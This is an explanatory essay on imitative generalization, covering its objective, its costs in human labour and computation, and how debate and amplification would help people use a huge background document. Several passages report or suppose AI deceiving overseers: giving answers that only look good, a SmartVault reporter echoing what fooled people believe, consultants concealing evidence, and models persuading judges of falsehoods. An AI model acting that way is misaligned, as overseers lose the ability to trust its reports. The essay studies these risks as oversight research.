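# The cost of human judgment in imitative generalization

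## What imitative generalization asks people to do

Imitative generalization is a proposed way to train a machine learning system on questions with known answers and then get trustworthy answers to different questions, including ones nobody can check. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 as "learning the prior". His colleague Barnes (2021) gave it its present name and a simpler form in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A search procedure looks for a document of background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known answers. People then use the best document it finds to answer the new questions, and a neural network learns to imitate them.

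Imitative generalization is still only a proposal. Beth Barnes told Filan (2021), in an interview for the podcast AXRP, that the researchers had a direction that seemed right but no version that seemed likely to work.

The problem appears even in ordinary image labelling. D is the set of examples with known answers, each pairing an input x, such as a photograph of a dog, with an answer y, the breed. D* is the set of questions that still need answers. The usual approach trains a neural network on D and applies it directly to D*. Such a network, called a direct predictor, tends to do well when the two sets are similar. In Barnes's example, every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D* are standing on grass. A network can do equally well on D by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog or that a husky is a picture with a lot of white in its lower half. There is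 little reason to expect the network's design to favour the sensible rule.

Barnes assumes labellers who know what dogs are but know no breeds and have no guidebook to consult. They would still readily guess that a breed name refers to the animal and not to the ground under it.

Christiano wants that human expectation, rather than a network's accidental biases, to determine how lessons from D carry over to D*. Little is at stake in the dog example. But when a capable system advises on matters nobody can verify, training it on the checkable questions might just as easily produce a system that gives whatever answer looks best to its overseers.

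If D were small, a person could simply read it, draw the lessons and answer the questions in D*. If D* were too big for that, people could answer a random sample of the questions, and a network could learn to imitate their answers on the rest. Because the sample and the rest come from the same pool, the network would never have to extrapolate to an unfamiliar kind of question. The hard case is when D has billions of examples, too many for anyone to read. People then get a background document, called z, in place of D.

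### The objective and the steps

Suppose for a moment that a person could take in all of D. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this person would then assign to a document z:

P(z | D) = P(D | z) × P(z) / P(D)

An explanatory essay on the scheme, *notes on learning the prior*, gets from here to the objective in a couple of moves. P(D) is the same for every document, so it drops out of any comparison between documents. And if the examples are independent of one another given z, then P(D | z) is a product with one factor per example. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The best document, z*, is the one that maximizes

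log Prior(z) + the sum over all (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, z)

The first term is the plausibility score, the logarithm of the probability that people would assign to z before seeing any of D. Each term in the sum is based on the answer to a prediction query: how likely is answer y for input x if everything in z is true? A person can judge either probability without having read D. Nobody has to reason about more than one example at a time, and the only step that covers all of D is addition, which a computer can do.

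In Barnes's version the work runs as follows.

1. People judge how plausible candidate documents are. Hardly anyone can attach a probability to a whole document, so they compare two documents and pick the likelier, and a model fitted to these comparisons supplies the number.
2. People answer prediction queries on examples from D, each time taking some candidate z as given.
3. A search procedure looks for the z with the highest total. As it moves on to new kinds of document, people supply fresh judgments about those.
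4. People take the winner, z*, and use it to answer a sample of questions from D*.
5. A network trains on those answers and handles the remainder of D*.

Scoring a single candidate document takes one plausibility judgment, plus one prediction query for each example in D. No workforce could do this for every candidate in a long search, so the scheme also trains networks to predict people's judgments in steps 1 and 2, using training data that people provide. All this labour makes the final network's task easy. Its questions come from the same distribution as the ones people answered, and anyone who doubts one of its answers can give the question to a person who has z*.

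### The husky case in numbers

The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose D contains 1,000 photographs of dogs, in which every husky is on snow and no other dog is. Two candidate guidebooks differ only in their husky entry, which describes a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog in one and a picture with a lot of snow in the other.

| | Wolf-like dog | Snowy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability people give the right label, per photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 |
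| Sum of the log probabilities over D | −105.4 | −105.4 |
| Probability people give the guidebook before seeing D | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Plausibility score | −13.8 | −27.6 |
| Total | −119.2 | −133.0 |

The two guidebooks fit the data equally well, so the margin of 13.8 comes entirely from the plausibility score. People with the first guidebook correctly label a husky on grass in D*, while people with the second do not. Only the ratio between the two prior probabilities matters, here a million to one, so comparisons between documents can replace absolute probabilities.

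The plausibility score decides here only because the two guidebooks fit the data equally well. Suppose snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like build, and people with the snow guidebook give the right label a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.90. Over 1,000 photographs, that adds 22.0 to the snow guidebook's total, more than the 13.8 it loses on plausibility, so it wins. The break-even point is around 630 photographs, because the plausibility score enters the total once, however large D is, while the sum grows with every example. Human expectations can therefore decide between guidebooks that fit the data equally well, but with enough examples they are outweighed by even a slightly better fit. An entry saying that huskies in this particular collection usually stand on snow would give the sensible guidebook the extra accuracy on D without telling people that a husky on grass is some other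 dog, but the search has to find that entry.

In the interview, Barnes raised a more troublesome rival, a document that is in effect an instruction to copy the output of some big neural network. It would fit D very well, but it would also bring back the blind trust in a network's extrapolation that the scheme was meant to remove. To prevent this, people have to give that document a low enough plausibility score, and some other document has to describe enough of what the network has learned to score higher overall.

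### One best hypothesis, or a spread of them

The husky calculation picks the single hypothesis with the highest probability given the data, which statisticians call a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Christiano intended z to be able to state uncertain beliefs too, for instance that the number of people one infected person infects is somewhere between 2 and 3. Such a z describes a spread of belief over many hypotheses, and the first term of the objective becomes a penalty for how far that spread departs from what people believed at the start (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Barnes likewise told Filan that z isn't intended as a MAP estimate.

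Most write-ups read as if the search produces a single best guidebook. *Notes on learning the prior* points out the ambiguity and reports difficulty getting anything other than a MAP estimate from the existing concrete descriptions. The distinction matters most when the hypotheses are close in probability. If the odds against the snow hypothesis are a million to one, discarding it makes practically no difference. If they are three to two, a guidebook with only the likelier hypothesis would lead people to label the husky on grass far too confidently, while one that kept both hypotheses would lead them to hedge.

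### How long the document gets

In the first version of Christiano's proposal, z is a few pages long. It might contain a couple of explicit models for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions, and estimates of various quantities. A person can read it quickly, say how plausible it looks, and then assume it is true while making a forecast.

That is enough for human-level answers in a rather restrictive sense, because the forecasts are those of someone with a good briefing. A person who had spent years practising on D would do better, and a direct predictor trained on all of D quite possibly would too. A scheme that gives worse answers than the direct predictor, or takes much more computation to train, is unlikely to replace it.

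To do better, z has to hold more, and in Christiano's account it grows quickly. The next version is a library of books containing important facts about the world and useful rules of thumb. *Notes on learning the prior* illustrates this stage with a person who may spend a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. The version after that is a text trillions of words long, perhaps many orders of magnitude larger than the predictor. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years without a break. Nobody would write this text out; a second network would hold it implicitly and produce any given word on request. Christiano doubted that flat text would be workable even then, and preferred a tree in which each complicated object is explained in terms of slightly simpler ones, down to pieces that a person can read directly.

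The document is long largely because it is written text. Barnes asks the reader to imagine a blind labeller who has only the document to work from. It would have to explain how to process each photograph pixel by pixel, with calculations for detecting edges, before it could describe ears and tails. Sighted people need much less help with dogs, but nobody has an inborn sense of how proteins fold. Barnes therefore also considers a z that is itself a neural network with written annotations, one of which might state that a certain neuron indicates dog ears. People could then run the network and read the notes instead of detecting edges themselves. Christiano moved in the same direction. About a year after the original proposal, he had become less hopeful about a second network that holds an enormous text, and expected z to look more like the structure of the trained predictor.

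In every version except the first, people must still judge how plausible z is and what it implies about x, but they can no longer do so by reading z. Christiano proposes giving them AI assistance in one of two forms.

The first is amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person with a question that is too hard to answer alone. The person breaks it into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the results. Someone deciding where to go on holiday might ask one copy about flight prices, another about climates and another about passport rules. The model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the improved model serves as the assistant in the next round. At the start, the model's answers are random and the person can answer only easy questions. As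 the model learns to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. The person doesn't need to read all of a long text, because each subquestion can cover a smaller part of it, until the remaining subquestions each depend on an isolated fact.

The second is debate, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses. On the holiday question, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters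 are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. When a text is too long for the judge, the debaters may reveal small parts of it.

If z is the size of a library, two debaters could argue over what to predict about x, assuming everything in z is true, and quote only the few relevant passages. A judge looking at a photograph of a dog would need only the entries for breeds that look like that dog. The plausibility score is harder to break up this way because it concerns all of z at once.

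## How it compares in cost with training a predictor directly

Anyone who has D can skip the background document and train a direct predictor, which needs no guidebook and no human judgments beyond the known answers. Imitative generalization has to be competitive with this option. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a competitive solution as one that uses "only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark". The unaligned benchmark is the model a developer would train without considering safety, in this case the direct predictor.

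In a footnote they add that the cost should ideally scale sublinearly with that of the benchmark. They presumably mean the extra computation, since the safe method's total cost would eventually fall below the benchmark's if it scaled sublinearly. If the extra computation grows with the square root of the benchmark's cost, it rises from 10 units on a benchmark of 100 to 100 units on a benchmark of 10,000, and the overhead falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

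That definition covers only computation. Christiano's 2020 proposal also requires that forecasts on new questions resembling those in D be at least as good as a directly trained model's. So a competitive scheme needs only slightly more computation than the direct predictor and performs about as well.

Neither requirement includes human labour, but the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* does count it. In the essay's general sense, an alignment tax is any additional cost of aligning an AI system. This may be lost performance, development costs (researchers' time, computation, pay for human feedback) or delay before the system is ready to deploy. A scheme that needed billions of human judgments could pass ARC's test on computation and still be impractical because of the wages and delay involved.

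### Why a safe method has to be cheap

The *alignment tax* entry on the forum LessWrong credits Christiano with two approaches to the extra cost of a safe system. Either companies and governments are willing to pay it, or researchers reduce it. Asking for competitiveness is the second approach, taken mostly out of pessimism about anyone's willingness to pay. In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that pick incomprehensible plans could turn out to be very effective, and that somebody might then deploy one despite serious risks. They want to remove the economic incentive to do so.

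The incentive is stronger because the direct predictor's weakness is hard to see. A developer can measure how well it does on questions like those in D, but not on the questions in D*, whose answers can't be checked. Imitative generalization is supposed to be better on the questions in D*, so a developer who compares test scores would see its extra cost but not its benefit.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that an expensive method could survive in a market. The usual argument against this assumes that a company pays the extra cost on everything its systems do. But if fewer than 1 per cent of tasks carry catastrophic risk, the company could use the expensive system only for those. If the safe system costs 20 times as much per task and handles 1 per cent of tasks, the total bill rises by 19 per cent, which a company might well accept.

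Infrequent use of the finished system helps imitative generalization less than it would help a method that is merely slow to run, because most of the work comes before anyone asks a question from D*. The search for z has to score candidates against D however few questions follow. Developers could reduce that work by restricting D to one risky field, but then they have to hope that narrow models are enough. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar hope but set it aside, since they want a method that works even if AI systems quickly form broad and incomprehensible pictures of the world.

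### Harder to train, and perhaps worse at predicting

Christiano saw two gaps between his proposal and a competitive method. One is in training, where he thought finding z might be much harder than learning the direct predictor. The network that answers prediction queries in people's place might also be much harder to learn, because it has to output what people would predict for x given z, and z varies. In the husky case, it would need to reproduce people's answers under both the snow guidebook and the sensible one.

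Optimizing z and the network together may cause further problems. The search uses the network's estimates to choose the next z, while the network needs examples of human judgment near the current z. An error in the network can send the search towards documents that only appear to help people. Christiano hoped that the network would need to be accurate only in a small neighbourhood of the current z, which might not be much harder than learning to predict without any z. But that neighbourhood moves as the search progresses, and neither he nor Barnes estimates how much retraining this would take.

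The network also can't take a shortcut by learning facts about D itself. Christiano told a reader who suggested it might that the network is trained only to predict what people would say given x and z, so any knowledge of the data has to go into z before it can raise the score. Imitative generalization has to learn how people reason separately from what they ought to know, whereas a direct predictor can mix knowledge and reasoning in its weights in whatever way is most convenient.

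The other gap is in performance, because even if training went smoothly, people with a short z might predict worse than the direct predictor or a practised person. Barnes's dog labellers face a mild version of this problem. Describing a breed in words is probably much harder than teaching someone to recognise it from examples, and a person checking off listed features may do worse than one who recognises the breed at a glance. In her interview with Filan, she discussed a harder case, AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. She said that a text containing everything AlphaFold has learned would be horribly inefficient to optimize, and that people would have no idea what was going on.

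Christiano was fairly optimistic about the training gap, which he regarded as a concrete machine learning problem, and called the performance gap a central philosophical issue. The two gaps are hard to close together because a much larger z, with AI assistants to help people use it, should improve the predictions but, as Christiano acknowledged, may make the optimization even more difficult.

Christiano later argued that z should need to be only about as large as the weights of a direct predictor, because those weights are already a compressed version of what can be learned from D, and z only has to match them. But people can't read weights, and he conceded that looking for a version they can use might in some sense just reframe the original problem. Barnes similarly told Filan that z has to be about as easy to optimize as a big neural network while remaining something a person can understand.

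The size of each gap is still a matter of judgment. Christiano described the idea only at a very high level, and *notes on learning the prior* calls it an understatement to say that details remained to be worked out.

### The bill for unaided people

Some arithmetic shows why the scheme can't rely on people alone. The assumptions are round numbers for illustration, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

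| Task | Assumption | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one prediction query for each example in D, for one candidate z | 1 billion examples, 1 minute each | about 8,300 |
| Read a very long z once | 1 trillion words at 250 words a minute | about 33,000 |
| Glance once at every number in a z the size of a large network | 100 billion weights, 1 second each | about 14,000 |

The first figure, for scoring a single document, is large but not absurd. A hundred thousand people could do the work in a month, and at $20 an hour their wages would total about $333 million. A search that tried a thousand documents, very few by the standards of machine learning, would occupy the same workforce for 83 years and cost $333 billion.

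Allowing one minute per example also assumes that the workers already know what z contains. If z is a trillion words long, each of the hundred thousand workers would first need 33,000 years to read it.

People could score each document on a random sample of D instead. Ten thousand examples take about 167 hours, a month's work for one person, and are enough to show when one document fits the data much better than another, but not when the two fit almost equally well. If the difference between two documents' log probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, a sample of 10,000 leaves an error of roughly a million in the estimated difference between their totals over all of D. The plausibility scores in the husky case differed by 13.8, so an error that large would hide the effect of human expectations about dogs.

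Imitative generalization is therefore nowhere near competitive when people work unaided. For it to be competitive, judgment models and AI assistants have to do nearly all of this labour, and the computation they use counts towards the small overhead that ARC's definition allows.

### Science, gradient descent and the missing diamond

ARC's report gives the fullest argument for using imitative generalization despite these costs. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so ARC wants to train a second component, the reporter, to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

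People have to supply the reporter's training answers. If they have less information than the predictor, a reporter could score perfectly by giving the answers people would believe after watching the video, and it would keep giving those answers when a clever plan had fooled them. The people labeling the examples therefore need roughly the same information as the predictor.

One way to give people the predictor's knowledge is to speed up science. AI assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until human understanding caught up. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that amplification or debate can make such assistants honest. They object that an assistant good enough to give people the same knowledge in a form they understand might take much more computation to train than the predictor did. The predictor got its knowledge by gradient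 descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In their example, a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does could easily take more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold.

This argument shows only that the strategy could fail. ARC rejects a strategy as soon as someone describes a plausible situation in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that someone could still overturn the argument with a good case that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. They don't estimate the difference in cost.

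Imitative generalization is meant to remove that difference. ARC represents a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Here z is a proposed change to this net, scored as before on its plausibility and its predictions. People adopt the highest-scoring change in full, with help from AI assistants if it is too large to take in, and don't have to discover it by experiment.

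The hope is to find the best such change with the same amount of computation as training the predictor directly. The report doesn't show that this is possible. ARC considers the scheme even more speculative than AI-assisted science, but assumes that somebody will overcome its technical difficulties, including this one, so that it can consider the next objection.

That objection is ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts of two models of the world. ARC would like z to add, say, a better account of how transistors behave and leave ordinary notions such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best-predicting net has no variable for a diamond. It might also have a variable with that name that stands for something else, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted the new net could predict every frame of the video without being able to tell whether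 the diamond was in the room.

Cheaper computation would deal with the objection to AI-assisted science and help with the search for z, but it wouldn't help with the missing diamond, because in that case the search would already have found the net that predicts best. This problem doesn't show up in the dog example, because the labels in D and the answers people want for D* are both breeds, so a guidebook that fits D has to be about breeds. In the SmartVault, D consists of videos, while the question that matters is about a diamond.

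Christiano and colleagues think that people given the unfamiliar net might be able to work out which parts of it correspond to diamonds, perhaps in a few years, even if discovering the net through science would have taken tens of thousands. They don't expect anyone to have time to do this in practice. They want to know how people would recognise the right correspondence if they had the time, which they consider an open problem.

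### Whether debate could manage without the document

A reader commenting on Barnes's post raised the possibility that z is unnecessary if people need amplification or debate to use it anyway. People and their AI assistants could instead answer the questions in D* directly, browsing D whenever they needed information from it. The reader asked whether z made the answers any safer or only made the system more capable.

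Barnes replied that the two are hard to separate. A model knows some answers only because it has learned from a huge dataset. Without z, people can go back through the dataset every time such a question comes up, which is very slow. They can also refuse to trust the answer, which wastes what the model knows, or hope that it is right, which creates a safety problem. She thought debate alone would need subtrees as large as the whole training set at arbitrary points in the argument to match debate with z, which she considered a ridiculous amount of computation.

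Taken literally, her answer is puzzling, because a debate judge has to follow only one path through the tree of arguments. Her interview with Filan includes an example of how that could work here. One debater says that physics problems come out right more often with energy arguments than with force arguments, citing only experience. In the standard form of debate, this debater would state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent would challenge whichever figure was false. They would then split that half and repeat the process. A billion examples take only 30 halvings, so the judge would hear a short exchange and look at a single example.

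Barnes explained that the problem is with the debaters. The opponent needs the true figure for each half to know which one to challenge, and an efficient model will have discarded those records. The opponent could recompute the figures by running the rule over all of D. As a rule of thumb, running a network on an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it. By that estimate, if the original training went through D once, checking one such claim takes about a third of the computation of the training run, and checking three takes about as much as training the network again, which makes "ridiculous" a fair description.

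But debaters don't always need the whole of D. They could agree to test the rule on 10,000 random examples, which would measure its success rate to within about one percentage point and use a 300,000th of the compute of a training run. If energy arguments work noticeably better than force arguments, that would be enough to show it. Sampling doesn't work for a rule that applies to one example in ten million, because the sample would almost certainly contain no relevant case. D would contain about a hundred, though, and the debaters could read them if a search tool can find them. Christiano's original proposal already set aside questions that depend on a small part of D, because people can study that part without any z.

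Barnes's argument is much stronger for knowledge that consists of a great many faint regularities. Suppose one way of reading a protein sequence is a hundredth of a percentage point more accurate than another. Just reducing the sampling error to the size of that advantage takes about 25 million examples, and a prediction may depend on thousands of such advantages at once. A debater therefore can't support the prediction with a short list of examples or remember the evidence for it. Direct predictors are also most useful for this kind of knowledge, so debate without z would probably fall behind them where competitiveness matters most.

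Barnes told Filan that with imitative generalization "you just do one pass over all your data" and afterwards consult the resulting object. This saves work if there are many questions to answer. If finding z takes as much work as one training run, the method starts to save work after three questions that would each have required a full check of D, or after 300,000 that a sample could have settled. But "one pass" is optimistic about the search, because scoring even one candidate exactly takes a pass through D. The phrase fits only if the search can improve z during the pass, the way gradient descent improves a network.

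The saving also depends on z's length and content. A reader of Christiano's proposal argued to him that if amplification can handle an enormous z, it can presumably handle an enormous D, so z has a clear advantage only if it is much smaller. A trillion-word z would be ten times as long as a D made up of a billion examples of 100 words each. Christiano answered that people and their assistants would still have to decide what to do with D, and that the result would have to be at least as useful as what machine learning gets out of the same data. The reader found this compelling but not decisive. Christiano's answer does imply that z could be worth having even when it is longer than D, because z would contain conclusions that people using D would have to work out again for every question.

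Debate can also be used to search for z. In a footnote to their report, Christiano and colleagues describe a special form of debate in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and people evaluate them against the training set. This would achieve much the same result as imitative generalization. But a single move in such a debate would be about as large as all of the debater's parameters, so the judge would again have too much to read.

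## Predicting with a document too long to read

Answering a prediction query is supposed to be easier than judging how plausible the whole document z is, even though nobody can read its trillions of words first. This hope depends on locality, the idea that any one x usually depends on only a small part of z. *Notes on learning the prior* describes a person asking a model that holds z for just the facts they think they need.

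A person who needs only 500 words of z still has to find the right 500. Christiano suggested either having debaters quote the relevant passages or structuring z as a tree that a person unpacks one step at a time. Researchers have tried something like each method, though on texts no longer than a short story or a novel.

### Debaters who quote the document

With debate, the judge reads only what the debaters write and quote, so z could be a thousand times longer without increasing the judge's reading time.

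In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement with short science-fiction stories, typically of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and each had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. They argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 900 words altogether, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single model, called a consultant, that argued for one assigned answer.

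| What the judge had | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89 per cent comes from the dataset's original annotators, and Khan and colleagues expect that people with the text would do at least that well on the questions they selected. Even so, debate brought people who had never seen the story close to the accuracy of people who had. The judges' confidence was also informative, which is useful when the scheme needs probabilities. In debates where the judge couldn't intervene, judges were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

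Each such debate also takes the judge little time. Reading 900 words takes under four minutes, so 10,000 prediction queries would take about 600 hours of reading.

The stories were a favourable case, however. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so the text always settled the answer. The judges also read about 900 words, which is about a sixth of the story's length but only about a billionth of a trillion-word z. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions that need much more evidence. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early debate experiments on the same dataset, QuALITY, often failed to improve on simple baselines.

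The consultant is also a weak baseline, because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger one, open consultancy, in which a capable model argues for whichever answer it favours. None of the extra assistance the researchers gave human judges improved overall accuracy. They also knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. They tried only simple protocols, on questions with two answers. Still, if the model that has access to z is honest, asking it may work as well as a debate and take less effort. The case for debate is that nobody knows whether the model is honest. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with a consultant.

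A judge who hasn't read z is also unusually easy to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which models persuaded people of falsehoods as readily as of truths when those people had little confidence in their own answer. Falsehoods were less persuasive, relative to truths, to people who were already confident of the truth. Few judges will be confident about what z contains if they haven't read it. They therefore have more need of verified quotations and an opponent, though these may not be enough.

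More recent experiments are only indirectly relevant here. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, models worked together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that the judge could check, and the judge's accuracy rose by 12.9 per cent on average. Reducing a dispute about z to one quoted passage would be a similar step. The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the paper didn't test whether they could recover information from a hidden text.

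### A tree of explanations

The tree comes from an earlier idea of Christiano's called approval-maximizing representations. It starts with snippets of English that a person can read in five seconds. A message consists of a snippet with references to other messages, up to 1,000 pieces in all. An encoder network compresses the message into a symbol, and a decoder network expands it again. A person with an AI assistant compares the expanded version with the original, and these judgments train both networks to keep what matters. The symbols then serve as pieces of larger messages, so a symbol one level up can stand for a million snippets. To read a symbol, a person expands it, looks at its pieces, and expands those only where the question requires it.

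A simplified tree shows why this could take a person little time. Suppose z is a trillion words long, divided into ten billion leaves of 100 words each. Every ten leaves have a 100-word summary above them, every ten summaries have another, and so on up to a single root, ten levels above the leaves. A person at the root reads the ten summaries below it, picks the most relevant, reads the ten texts below that one, and continues to a leaf. Each choice requires reading 1,000 words, so ten choices require 10,000. At 250 words a minute, that takes 40 minutes, compared with 7,600 years for the whole text. Making z ten times longer would add one level to the tree and four minutes to the reading.

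At that rate, people could answer 10,000 prediction queries in about 3.3 working years, which a large developer could easily pay for. Answering one query for each of a billion examples in D would take about 333,000 working years. The tree therefore makes it practical to collect training data for a judgment model, but the model is still needed.

The calculation assumes that the summaries are faithful and point to the right branch. A person who picks the right branch 99 per cent of the time reaches the right leaf on about 90 per cent of attempts, but at 95 per cent per choice, this falls to about 60 per cent. They can go back up and try elsewhere if they notice the mistake, but they may not notice it if the leaf they reach is plausible but less relevant.

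A summary at the upper levels is hard to make faithful, because its 100 words cover 100 billion. It can't convey what those words say and can serve only as a heading in a catalogue. That is enough if the relevant fact is filed under the heading where someone with the question would look. Christiano acknowledged that an encoder can't keep all the information in every message, and thought it completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

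Summaries can also mislead by leaving something out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that clinical summaries written by language models had hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent, and adds that an omission can reverse the meaning even when every statement in the summary comes from the source. Clinical notes are very different from z, but the omission figure can illustrate how small failures add up. In the simplified tree, a person has to go through nine summaries to reach a leaf. If each had a 3.45 per cent chance of omitting what the person needed to find the leaf, the person would miss it 27 per cent of the time.

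Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and others built a small version of such a tree at OpenAI, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They summarized novels using versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book at the third level above the passages. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so they didn't have to read the book, which took more than 12 hours on average. Reading a book and summarizing it took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

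Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rate its summaries. The larger model, with 175 billion parameters, got 6 out of 7 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries, a score human summaries sometimes received too, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those people wrote. Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than for any individual step, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. Since people compared a summary only with its immediate input, they couldn't correct an error already in that input. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original text might have helped, but this was hard to arrange because the models could process only a limited amount of text at once.

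Wu and colleagues also gave the summaries to another model and asked it questions about the stories, which is closer to a prediction query. The model scored 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the final summary, and 21.0 when it used the longer summaries one level down. An earlier system that retrieved passages from the full text scored 32.0. The comparison is imperfect because the summarizer hadn't been trained for question answering. But someone who writes a summary before knowing the question has to guess what will matter, while a search for passages can start from the question. For imitative generalization, that favours a tree whose nodes people can question over one with fixed summaries.

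### Predictions that need many passages

Reaching one leaf takes forty minutes of reading. A prediction that depends on facts scattered through z takes much longer. The next table uses the same simplified tree and assumes that the relevant leaves are spread evenly, so that their paths share the upper levels. A working year is again 2,000 hours.

| Relevant leaves | Words to read | Time for one prediction query |
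|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 811,000 | 54 hours |
| 10,000 | 61 million | 2 working years |
| 1 million | 4.1 billion | 137 working years |

AI assistants could do this reading, but in the case shown in the last row they would need to open about four million nodes for a single prediction, while a direct predictor needs only one run of its network.

The leaves may also be harder to find when none of them looks important alone. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment between two characters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme can disappear before the final summary. In a mystery, a detail may matter only much later. The model can also lack context at the bottom of the tree. Given only a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the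 model reported a marriage proposal.

Tests with long texts similarly show that models are better at finding one fact than at combining many. *Oolong* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which the answer depends on information from many parts of a long text, and the frontier models of the time did poorly on it. By contrast, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment on the most local kind of question, models found a single fact planted in a long text nearly 100 per cent of the time, with or without help in splitting up the text.

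*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports the earlier experiment. The method keeps the long text outside the model. The model writes programs to inspect the text, splits it into parts and calls copies of itself on the parts, much like a person using amplification to consult z. It handled texts more than ten times as long as the model could take in at once. With GPT-5, the median improvement across the benchmarks tested was 26 per cent over compaction, a method that condenses the text as it goes, at comparable cost. Results also improved substantially on the Oolong benchmark, which suggests that a model that can divide up the work can make progress even when the relevant facts are scattered.

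By default, the copies in that experiment didn't call further copies. One level of calls goes further there than in the simplified tree, because a program can search for a word and jump straight to the right passage, but it still falls far short of handling a z of a trillion words. *Think, But Don't Overthink* repeated the core experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that recursion could also lead to redundant calls, long delays and a rapid increase in generated text. If much of that happened, an approach that has to stay within a small overhead would exceed it.

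Organizing z well partly solves the problem of scattered facts. If a thousand observations about protein sequences add up to one rule, z can state the rule in one place. The objective favours well-organized documents, because the sum over D measures how well people predict with z, and they predict badly when they can't find what they need. But the objective only rewards organization that helps with questions in D. A question in D* may need facts that no question in D brought together, so a document with a good score could still be badly arranged for it.

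### The passage that nobody cites

Sometimes a prediction depends on a single passage in a part of z where nobody would think to look. Suppose the guidebook's section on cameras mentions that one batch of photographs makes brown fur look grey. Anyone identifying a dog from that batch needs to know this, but they will go to the section on breeds, find a relevant entry, and have no reason to keep looking.

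Debate offers some protection, because the opponent gains by producing the missing passage. But when Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. These debaters could read the entire story and had only 5,000 words to choose from. Both debaters in each match were also copies of the same model, so if one overlooked a passage, the other may well have missed it too.

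The danger with a single adviser is that they may conceal evidence. Judges' most common error with consultants was failing to get the key quotations from one who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier experiments, in which human consultants misled many judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. Unlike someone who has read the text, a judge who hasn't can't easily notice what is missing and must think of the right question to ask.

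Anyone moving through the tree has to decide at every level whether anything under a heading could bear on x, which can be nearly as hard as predicting y. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting up a hard task helps only as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. It adds that some parts remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant a given experiment is to a conclusion about an AI system. The paper leaves open how far the parts are easier to judge in alignment research. For a prediction query, that presumably depends on the subject, because there are obvious headings for dog breeds but not for the causes of a recession.

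### Skill that text conveys badly

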